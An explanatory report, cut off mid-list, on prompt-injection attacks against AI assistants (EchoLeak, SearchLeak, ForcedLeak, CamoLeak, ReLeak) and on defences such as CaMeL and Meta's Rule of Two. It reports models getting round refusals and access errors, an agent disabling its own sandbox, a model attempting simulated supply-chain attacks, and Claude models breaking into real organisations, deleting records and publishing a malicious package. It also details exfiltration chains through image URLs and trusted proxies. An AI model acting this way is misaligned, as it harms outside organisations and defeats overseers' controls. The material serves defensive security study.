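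The SearchLeak attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft page. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Copilot's search page took text from the link's address and ran it as the user's own query, so the user only had to click once. This resembles cross-site request forgery, with a prompt as the forged request.

A model that always recognised planted instructions would have ignored the EchoLeak email. It probably would not have stopped SearchLeak, because that attack's prompt reached the model as the user's query. A more cautious model might still have refused to put an email's contents into an image address.

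A filter on Copilot's page should then have neutralised the image. In EchoLeak, the filter missed some ways of writing links and images. In SearchLeak, the filter neutralised the reply only once it was finished, but the browser displayed the reply while Copilot was still writing it and requested the image before the filter had acted. This bug is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

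The content security policy was the last barrier, and both attacks got past it through a trusted proxy. EchoLeak used a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses, and SearchLeak used Bing's image search. Varonis calls the Bing step SSRF, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) classify the Teams step the same way in *EchoLeak*. The label fits Bing loosely, since the feature is meant to fetch pictures from addresses that users supply. The mistake was putting such a service on Copilot's allowlist.

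Copilot supplied the private data in both attacks. Without it, an outsider could still have made Bing or Teams fetch a web address, but the address would have contained only what the outsider already knew. Varonis says that SearchLeak needed all three links in its chain, so it meets the definition of a combination, as does EchoLeak.

Varonis considers the prompt carried in a link the new part of SearchLeak, and the timing flaw and SSRF old kinds of bug. In EchoLeak, the incomplete filter and the proxy were the old parts. Ravia calls the new part an "LLM Scope Violation", in which an outsider's text makes a model use the company's internal data. This is a form of the confused deputy, and Ravia compares it to a program with few rights using a more privileged one. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the attack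 an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. The security company Zenity traces the use of images to send data out to a demonstration against Bing's assistant in June 2023. EchoLeak's real advance was that an outsider could start the attack by email without persuading the victim to open anything.

Microsoft repaired both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It completed the EchoLeak fix in May 2025. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that companies can restrict its use of outside messages. Varonis doesn't specify which of the three links in the SearchLeak attack chain Microsoft changed.

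Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it found no evidence that anyone had misused SearchLeak, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The article gives CVSS scores of 9.3 for EchoLeak and 6.5 for SearchLeak. It attributes SearchLeak's lower score to the need for a user to click a link, although Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale.

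### An expired domain and a signed image

The ForcedLeak attack depended on a domain that Salesforce had let expire. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for running agents that work with a company's customer records. Some companies also have a website form where potential customers, known as leads, enter their details. Noma Security found that an attacker could plant instructions in this form. When an employee later asked an agent about the attacker's entry, the agent would collect other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image.

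The content security policy should have blocked the request, but it still allowed a domain that Salesforce no longer owned. Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the data on their own server. An expired domain on an allowlist is an ordinary misconfiguration, and it exposed customer records here because the agent supplied them. A model that recognised the malicious instructions in the form would have prevented the leak.

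Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it became public on 25 September. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) gives its CVSS score as 9.4. Salesforce took back the domain, corrected the policy, and limited its agents to sending output to a new list of trusted addresses. Taking back the domain would have stopped ForcedLeak, but the list also protects against other attacks that use unapproved domains.

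Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, which answers developers' questions about code and can read whatever the developer can. An outsider could hide instructions in a proposed change to a project. When a developer asked Copilot Chat about the change, it followed the instructions and searched the developer's private projects. The researcher used this attack to obtain the description of an unpublished security flaw and to search a victim's code for cloud access keys.

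GitHub already had a defence against leaks through images. Its policy allowed images only from its own domains, and its image service fetched an outside image only if GitHub had signed the address. The signing was meant to stop attackers from making up addresses that contained private data, but Legit Security found a way to send the data out using only addresses that GitHub had signed in advance.

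Without Copilot Chat, the image service would have had no private code to leak. A model that always recognised planted instructions would have ignored the hidden text, but once Copilot Chat's model had followed it, the signature check could not protect the data. Reddy and Gujral expect a signed image proxy to block leaks like EchoLeak's, but they ran no experiments. CamoLeak got through a proxy of this kind, but Reddy and Gujral's version would also make signed addresses expire, which might have made the attack harder.

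GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by switching off all images in Copilot Chat, and Legit Security's findings became public in October. In 2024, GitHub had made a narrower repair to the version of Copilot Chat for the VS Code editor. Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that this repair blocked images from untrusted domains, which would not have stopped an attack that used GitHub's own image service. Switching off all images prevented any leak through them, but users lost a feature. Legit Security had also leaked data through a link that the user had to click, and doesn't say whether GitHub fixed that too.

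Copilot Chat could also do harm even without a way to send data out. The hidden instructions made it recommend a malicious software package, and a developer who trusted the recommendation might have installed it.

### Did the repairs close a class of flaw or one route?

The table lists five sets of findings about Microsoft's Copilot assistants, published between June 2025 and December 2026.

| Finding | Product | How the prompt got in | How the data got out | Date of repair |
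|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link | Copilot's own page fetching | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot's search | Link | Image, through Bing | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Link | Copilot's own page fetching | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, saved file link or code | September to November 2026 |

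Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A safeguard removed private data from the addresses Copilot fetched, but only on the first request. After that, the attacker's server could keep sending new instructions, even if the victim had closed the Copilot tab. Varonis wrote that the flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Five months later, it published SearchLeak, an attack that got into Microsoft 365 Copilot the same way, and said it was surprised that this worked.

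In CoSnitch, a link made Copilot run a prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could have Copilot search the user's connected services, such as Gmail, and then summarise a web page whose address contained the results, which sent them out. Copilot fetched the page itself, so no browser policy applied. Varonis repeatedly asked Copilot why such an attack was impossible, and from its answers learned of the undocumented setting that ran the prompt. A model that always recognised planted instructions would probably still have run the prompt in the link, because it arrived as the user's own, though it would have refused the memory change described earlier, which came from a web page.

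On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published ReLeak, a set of three attacks that, like EchoLeak, need only an email and no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that one barrier that failed was a documented block on outgoing traffic from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Microsoft released the three fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Neither Varonis nor Cato knows of any real attacks using these flaws, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign".

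The allowlist that Ravia printed in 2025, which included both Teams and Bing, is the strongest evidence that Microsoft closed routes one at a time. Microsoft stopped EchoLeak, but a year later Copilot's search page still allowed images from Bing, and Bing still fetched outside addresses. If Microsoft had removed every service that fetches outside addresses from its allowlists, SearchLeak would have had no way to send data out. Microsoft's work on Reprompt also did not prevent a link from submitting a prompt in the company version of Copilot.

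EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over the course of a year, though The Next Web describes "three disclosures in six months". It also says each got past the previous fix, but Reprompt attacked a different product from EchoLeak through a different entry point. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft finished fixing Reprompt. Microsoft took eight months to fix CoSnitch, so it is better evidence of slow fixes than of a way round the Reprompt fix.

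The number of findings also depends on how hard researchers look. Two teams produced all five findings in the table, and a team that has found one flaw in a product knows where to look for the next. Microsoft may have made broader changes that it hasn't described. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that nobody outside the company knows how it repaired CoSnitch. Cato says "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

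Microsoft's January 2026 patch for ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520), a flaw in its agent-building platform Copilot Studio, also fell short. In April, the company Capsule Security reported that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking, according to Claw Times.

Salesforce had a similar problem even though its repair was broader. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that Capsule Security reported another way to get data out of Agentforce through a public form in the same month. A list of trusted web addresses does not restrict an agent's ability to send email. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, and it made human confirmation the default when agents act by email.

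Varonis recommends two fixes, each of which would block a whole class of leaks: reviewing every approved domain that fetches URLs supplied by users, and sanitising a model's output as the page displays it rather than afterwards. Either fix would have stopped SearchLeak but not CoSnitch, because in CoSnitch Copilot sent the data from Microsoft's servers, using the same feature that lets it summarise a web page.

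## The argument that the surrounding system must carry the defence

GitHub stopped CamoLeak by switching off images, Salesforce limited where its agents could send output, and ServiceNow removed the agent that could create administrators. Each repair changed the software around the model. Many security researchers think defenders should generally work this way, and their argument has three premises: no current model reliably separates instructions from data, even a model that rarely fails can't guarantee protection against a persistent attacker, and some controls work no matter what the model does. If all three are true, designers should expect an attacker to sometimes take over the model's output, and should build the system so that this does little harm.

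### No model reliably separates instructions from data

David C proposed this premise in a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. It rests on the fact that a prompt has no boundary between instructions and data. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

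Some companies that build models agree. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

The best evidence against this argument comes from newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 planted attacks without any outside protection. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might have worked, and cite a large red-teaming exercise in which every leading model failed at least sometimes.

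David C's reasoning also explains why nobody can promise that a model will never confuse data with instructions, but it doesn't show that the confusion must be common. People hear instructions and other information through the same ears and can usually tell them apart. If models failed rarely enough, the lack of a boundary between data and instructions might not matter much, so the argument also depends on showing that rare failures are dangerous.

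### A low failure rate is not a guarantee

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) says that a model that resists planted instructions in 99% of attempts gets "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through.

If each of an attacker's n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at 1%, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If the model fails only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker sends 1,000 emails instead.

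Attack attempts may not be independent, which can lower or raise an attacker's chance of success. If one planted text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 texts picked at random from a large supply has about a 63% chance. An attacker may do better still by paying for access to the same model, testing texts in private and sending the victim only one that has already worked.

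A perfect test score should be read with the same caution. All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, but Peters-Gill and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate that extends to 0.4%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

Defenders can try to reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging and responding to failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them. This is less useful when attackers rehearse privately, although they may not be able to copy the victim's whole setup.

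Another objection is that few defences come with a guarantee. Banks tolerate some card fraud because preventing all of it would cost more than the fraud does. Similarly, a 1% failure rate is tolerable for an assistant that summarises restaurant reviews, where planted text might lead someone to a bad restaurant, but not for an agent that can empty a bank account. The arithmetic therefore supports extra protection where a single successful attack does serious damage, which is a narrower conclusion than "99% is a failing grade" suggests.

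### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The remaining premise needs an example of a control that works even after planted text has fooled a model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

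1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the required type, such as an email address.
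4. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the privileged model. It labels the value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything the program derives from the value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the inputs and allows or refuses the call. If the address came from an untrusted source, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

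An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. An earlier design Willison proposed in 2023 also had two models but no labels, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between protecting the control flow (which actions happen) and protecting the data flow (what goes into them).

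CaMeL would probably have stopped the attack on GitHub's MCP server. The user asked about the issues in a public repository, so the program would have read those issues and reported on them. Nothing written in an issue could have added a step that opened a private repository.

CaMeL would not have stopped ShadowPrompt or the ServiceNow attack in the same way, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and in those cases a bug let the attacker write the request. The privileged model would have planned the attacker's task, and an address in the forged request would have counted as trusted. CaMeL's separation would not have prevented AutoJack either, because the harm came from a script in a page that the user had asked the agent to open.

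Planted content can also still influence a program that contains choices. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They found that a deceptive web page could not add steps to the agent's plan but could steer the agent into the wrong branch of it. Policies help little here, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on where it lands.

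### What the separation costs

An agent can't plan some tasks before it starts reading. If a user tells it to do everything on the list in a colleague's email, the steps are in the email. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading.

Researchers often use the AgentDojo benchmark to measure how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with planted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. Other teams have since found lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version that stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers three of the four groups of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% without a defence and 52.6% with CaMeL.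 The tests used different models and versions of CaMeL, so they don't provide a single figure for how much usefulness is lost.

The results in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) suggest that enforcing policies causes much of the loss in completed tasks. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, four recent models using CaMeL's two-model design each completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. With the paper's own system, ELBA, the range fell from 14 to 18 tasks without policies to 8 to 10 with them.

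Better models reduce the loss in completed tasks that comes from planning without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. A better model can do less about a policy that refuses an address because of where it came from. With policies on, Claude Opus 4.8 still completed only six of the 21 Slack tasks.

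Planning without seeing the screen is harder for agents that work through one, because the program has to handle whatever might appear there. Using this approach, Foerster and colleagues retained up to 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of screen-based tasks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in completed tasks from defences like CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but argues that the usual comparison is unfair because an undefended agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone. In GitHub's Copilot Chat for the VS Code editor, the user has to approve any tool call that does more than read. A system that tracks where data came from needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy. In the paper's tests, basic tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number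 of completed tasks. This argument works well for products that would otherwise ask about every action, but users who have let an agent act freely will still notice that fewer tasks get done.

### Simpler designs and the Rule of Two

Many applications don't need a defence as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. It describes six designs that limit what an agent can do to get closer to this.

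| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
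| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Falsify a value that the plan uses |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value, unless a policy catches it |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message after the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the reply |

Context minimisation would help a car dealer whose customer tries to talk its chatbot into selling a car for one dollar. The model turns the customer's message into a search for current offers. The application then deletes the message, so the customer's arguments are no longer in the model's context when it writes its answer.

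David C recommends an even shorter rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's mailbox, because the stranger has none. It couldn't leak the user's other messages, but it also couldn't file the email in a folder.

Meta's Rule of Two is meant for developers deciding what to connect to an agent. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

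- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta suggests that an email assistant read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that do damage without sending any data out.

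To apply it, developers need to know what an agent can actually reach. A reviewer who checked only the formal permissions of Cline's issue-sorting agent might have counted two of the properties and missed the third, which the agent gained through the shared cache. A reviewer might also have decided that Microsoft 365 Copilot's search couldn't communicate with the outside because it only showed answers to the user, and missed that images in those answers could do so.

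Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege and accepts that some popular uses won't fit it, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It hopes that oversight agents might eventually supervise such agents. The rule limits harm whatever a model does, but with oversight agents that limit would again depend on a model's judgement.

### Who writes the policies and approves the exceptions

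Code can enforce a policy reliably, but somebody has to write the policy first. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A company therefore has to spell out limits it could previously leave to its employees' common sense.

CaMeL needs a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody checks as a whole. Willison has two decades of experience in application security and still doesn't fully understand the permission system for Amazon's cloud, so he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

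Some sensible rules can't be written as CaMeL policies, because each policy checks a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before any tool runs. If it finds a way for the program to break a rule, it sends that case back to the model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

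When a policy can't settle a case, the system may ask the user. Someone who gets too many of these questions may start to approve everything, a problem known as approval fatigue. The CaMeL paper lists it as a limitation, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Experts can make such mistakes too, and Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

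Repeated attempts can also defeat human approval. If a user has a 1% chance of approving each malicious request, independently of the others, an attacker who can present 100 requests has the same 63% chance as before of getting at least one approved.

Designers can make agents ask users fewer questions. Tallam and Miller would let an agent read public data after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and keep the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten, but one wrong answer lets all ten actions through. Their experiments count how often an agent would have to ask and assume that a person would approve the necessary steps. They show that a design can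 reduce the number of questions, but they don't measure how carefully real people answer or whether fewer questions lead to better decisions.

### Controls with bugs of their own

A control can work regardless of what the model does only if the control's own code is sound. In 2026 the security company Adversa AI examined 11 popular open-source agents for coding and computer use, and found that attackers could get past the command filters in ten of them. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) explains that these filters inspect the text of a command, but the shell interprets that text before running it, so a destructive command can look harmless to the filter. Adversa AI named the flaw GuardFall. The remaining agent, Continue, blocked every bypass the company tested.

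A faulty filter can do this harm only if an agent produces a dangerous command. If the command came from planted text, a model that always recognised such text would have prevented the harm. But the filters were meant to stop dangerous commands when the model failed, and in ten agents the filters could also fail.

DeepSeek Harness, an open-source tool for running coding agents, uses a stronger kind of control, a sandbox that stops an agent's commands from changing files outside the workspace. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that an agent could switch the sandbox off through the tool's control interface, which the agent could reach from inside the sandbox without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-82533, has a severity score of 9.4, and DeepSeek fixed it on 27 August 2026.

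The attack combined an ordinary bug, a missing login check, with a model weakness, because planted text had to prompt the agent to switch the sandbox off. A model that always recognised planted instructions would have left the sandbox on. If the user had made the interface reachable from other machines, the bug was dangerous even without planted text, because an outsider could use the interface directly.

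Controls that work on their own can also fail when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected every agent in a team with its own copy of CaMeL, but planted text still took over some of them. One agent correctly handled the text as untrusted data but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated requests as trusted. ShadowPrompt had the same effect, with software putting an attacker's words into the user's channel. On average, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. None succeeded after the researchers gave untrusted data a separate channel between agents.

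A partial control may provide no measurable protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a simplified check, based on CaMeL, that covers only commands. Neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, while training a model to resist planted instructions did. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% in three of the four models measured. The paper limits these findings to its own adaptations, so they are weak evidence against the full systems, but better evidence that a developer who borrows one part of a design shouldn't expect its full protection.

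Supporters of system-level controls can reply that bugs in code are easier to fix than a model's weaknesses. Once researchers had found the flaw in DeepSeek's sandbox, developers could fix it and write a test to catch it if it returned. Nobody can do that for a model's tendency to treat what it reads as true. This is a convincing reason to prefer system-level controls, but their guarantees depend on developers finding the bugs before attackers do.

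### The model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat models as they treat powerful insiders. His reason was that anyone capable who has access to important systems can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control; he didn't assume that models are malicious. Companies have decades of practice in managing that risk by establishing who someone is, limiting what that person can do, keeping records and containing the damage.

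Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", with controls outside the model and an authorised person who can always stop it in the middle of a task. He cites a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. DeepSeek Harness broke that principle by letting the agent switch off its own sandbox. Nadella would use models to test one another, but he warns that having one model watch another can produce "nested black boxes". That is a problem for Meta, which hopes to hand approvals to oversight agents.

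His comparison fits many of the documented attacks, in which the model was deceived much as a con artist deceives an employee. It fits less well in that a text that fools a model may work at every company using that model, even though a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next. Microsoft's own products show how hard the advice is to follow. Copilot had a content security policy outside the model, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past it through services that Microsoft had approved.

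Employers set limits, but they also look for payroll clerks who check before they pay. A clerk has to be able to pay people, and a spending cap won't stop a normal-sized payment to the wrong person. Similarly, an assistant that may email only the user's colleagues can't send a file to a stranger, but it can still send one colleague's salary to another.

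## The argument that the model must carry part of the defence

An assistant can email one colleague's salary to another even when every control outside the model works as its designers intended. People who want the model to carry part of the defence start from cases like this. They argue that an agent can do much harm within its legitimate permissions, that every system has undiscovered bugs, and that models are becoming much harder to divert.

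### Harm within the agent's permissions

Suppose a user tells an assistant to send a contract to Alex, and the address book lists two people with that name, a client and a supplier. The user writes to both regularly and is allowed to share the contract with either, so a permission check wouldn't block the wrong one. Only the rest of the conversation shows which Alex the user meant, and a program that checks addresses against a list can't interpret it.

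OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models make mistakes like this in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales software. The testers made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions, but left a safe way to complete each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tests, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. In the tests of unauthorised transactions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 6.8%.

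OpenAI also gives its deployed agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy reduced Sol's overall rate to 8.0%, but Astra's only to 3.0%. Like the written rules on the ticket site, it works only to the extent that the model applies it.

A low failure rate is no guarantee against a persistent attacker, who could search for wording that exploits even a 3% rate. This argument is much weaker for accidental mistakes, such as an assistant choosing the wrong Alex, because nobody is trying to cause them. Reducing their rate from 18.8% to 3.4% prevents about four in five.

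A separate classifier or the user can make the judgement instead of the agent's own model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now defaults to auto mode, in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. But a classifier that interprets what an action means is itself a model and can also misjudge. The user knows best which Alex is the right one, but asking about every email leads to approval fatigue.

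### Bugs that nobody has found yet

Developers can't write a specific control for an attack route they don't know about. But a model that recognised planted instructions would have stopped the attacks that used Salesforce's expired domain and Cline's shared cache, even with those bugs unfixed.

Least privilege also protects against unknown bugs. It would have stopped the Cline attack, because the agent would not have had a shell tool. But it can't remove the powers an agent needs for its work. If an unknown bug makes one of those powers dangerous, the model's response may be the only defence left.

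Sometimes the agent itself comes across a bug that it could exploit to finish a task. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model had refused to let the agent carry out an action, but some set-ups had gaps that would let the agent do it anyway. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and exploited the gaps in 0.3%. Astra did neither. In another test, the obstacle was an access error or a content rule, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Most of these situations had low stakes.

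OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in these tests might still ignore restrictions elsewhere. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on open-source projects and create fake identities. OpenAI included those findings in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement.

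### How training against prompt injection works

Developers make models more robust by attacking them during training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained it through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. The main model then trains against GPT-Red's attacks, and has to resist the malicious instructions and still complete the legitimate task. Without the second requirement, a model could score perfectly by ignoring everything it read.

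In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. Astra's training used the same approach, so its low rate partly reflects practice against this kind of attacker. TechRepublic notes that such rates measure attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

### What the 2026 tests measured

A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan allows a rough comparison between developers. It uses attacks that worked on several models, selected from public contests Gray Swan runs in which people attack AI agents. The attacks are meant to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money. They don't adapt to the model under test.

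In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of a model it also offers with different safeguards as Mythos 5.1. The test used 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, and an attacker's estimated chance of success was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer in the comparison, the estimated chance was 9.2% after 15 attempts. For most of the others, it was between 24% and 53%.

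OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra after 15 attempts on a set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its specific protections against prompt injection. In November, Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

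A score on fixed attacks also depends on which attacks the set includes. When Claude Opus 5 was released in July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, the same model's rate was 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and had begun to count answers from the older models that sometimes replace the one a user has chosen.

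Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from experience. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models, making 200 attempts per scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

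| Model | Earlier Shade | Earlier Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% between the two tests, although Opus 5 and the scenarios stayed the same. A low score therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the model. Anthropic considers the stronger test very generous to the attacker, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact task in advance and risks detection with each attempt. The test also favoured the newest models in one respect, because Shade had trained against older ones.

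Attacks succeeded much less often in other settings. In tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of Shade's 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic tested web browsing with attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, making ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and none did in auto mode, which combines the probes with the tool-call classifier.

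*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, reports that, without safeguards, the attack success rate in browsing was 80.41% for Opus 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview, its successor in that comparison. Models have clearly become better at resisting known attacks, but the coding results show that this improvement can largely disappear when the attacker improves too. This supports using the model as one layer of defence, but not as the last layer protecting something valuable.

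### The incidents with no attacker

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems although nobody had attacked the models or deceived them with planted text. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

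Anthropic found the first three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic named the company whose test environments were involved as Irregular. It found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Four models were involved:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the Python catalogue PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
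- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
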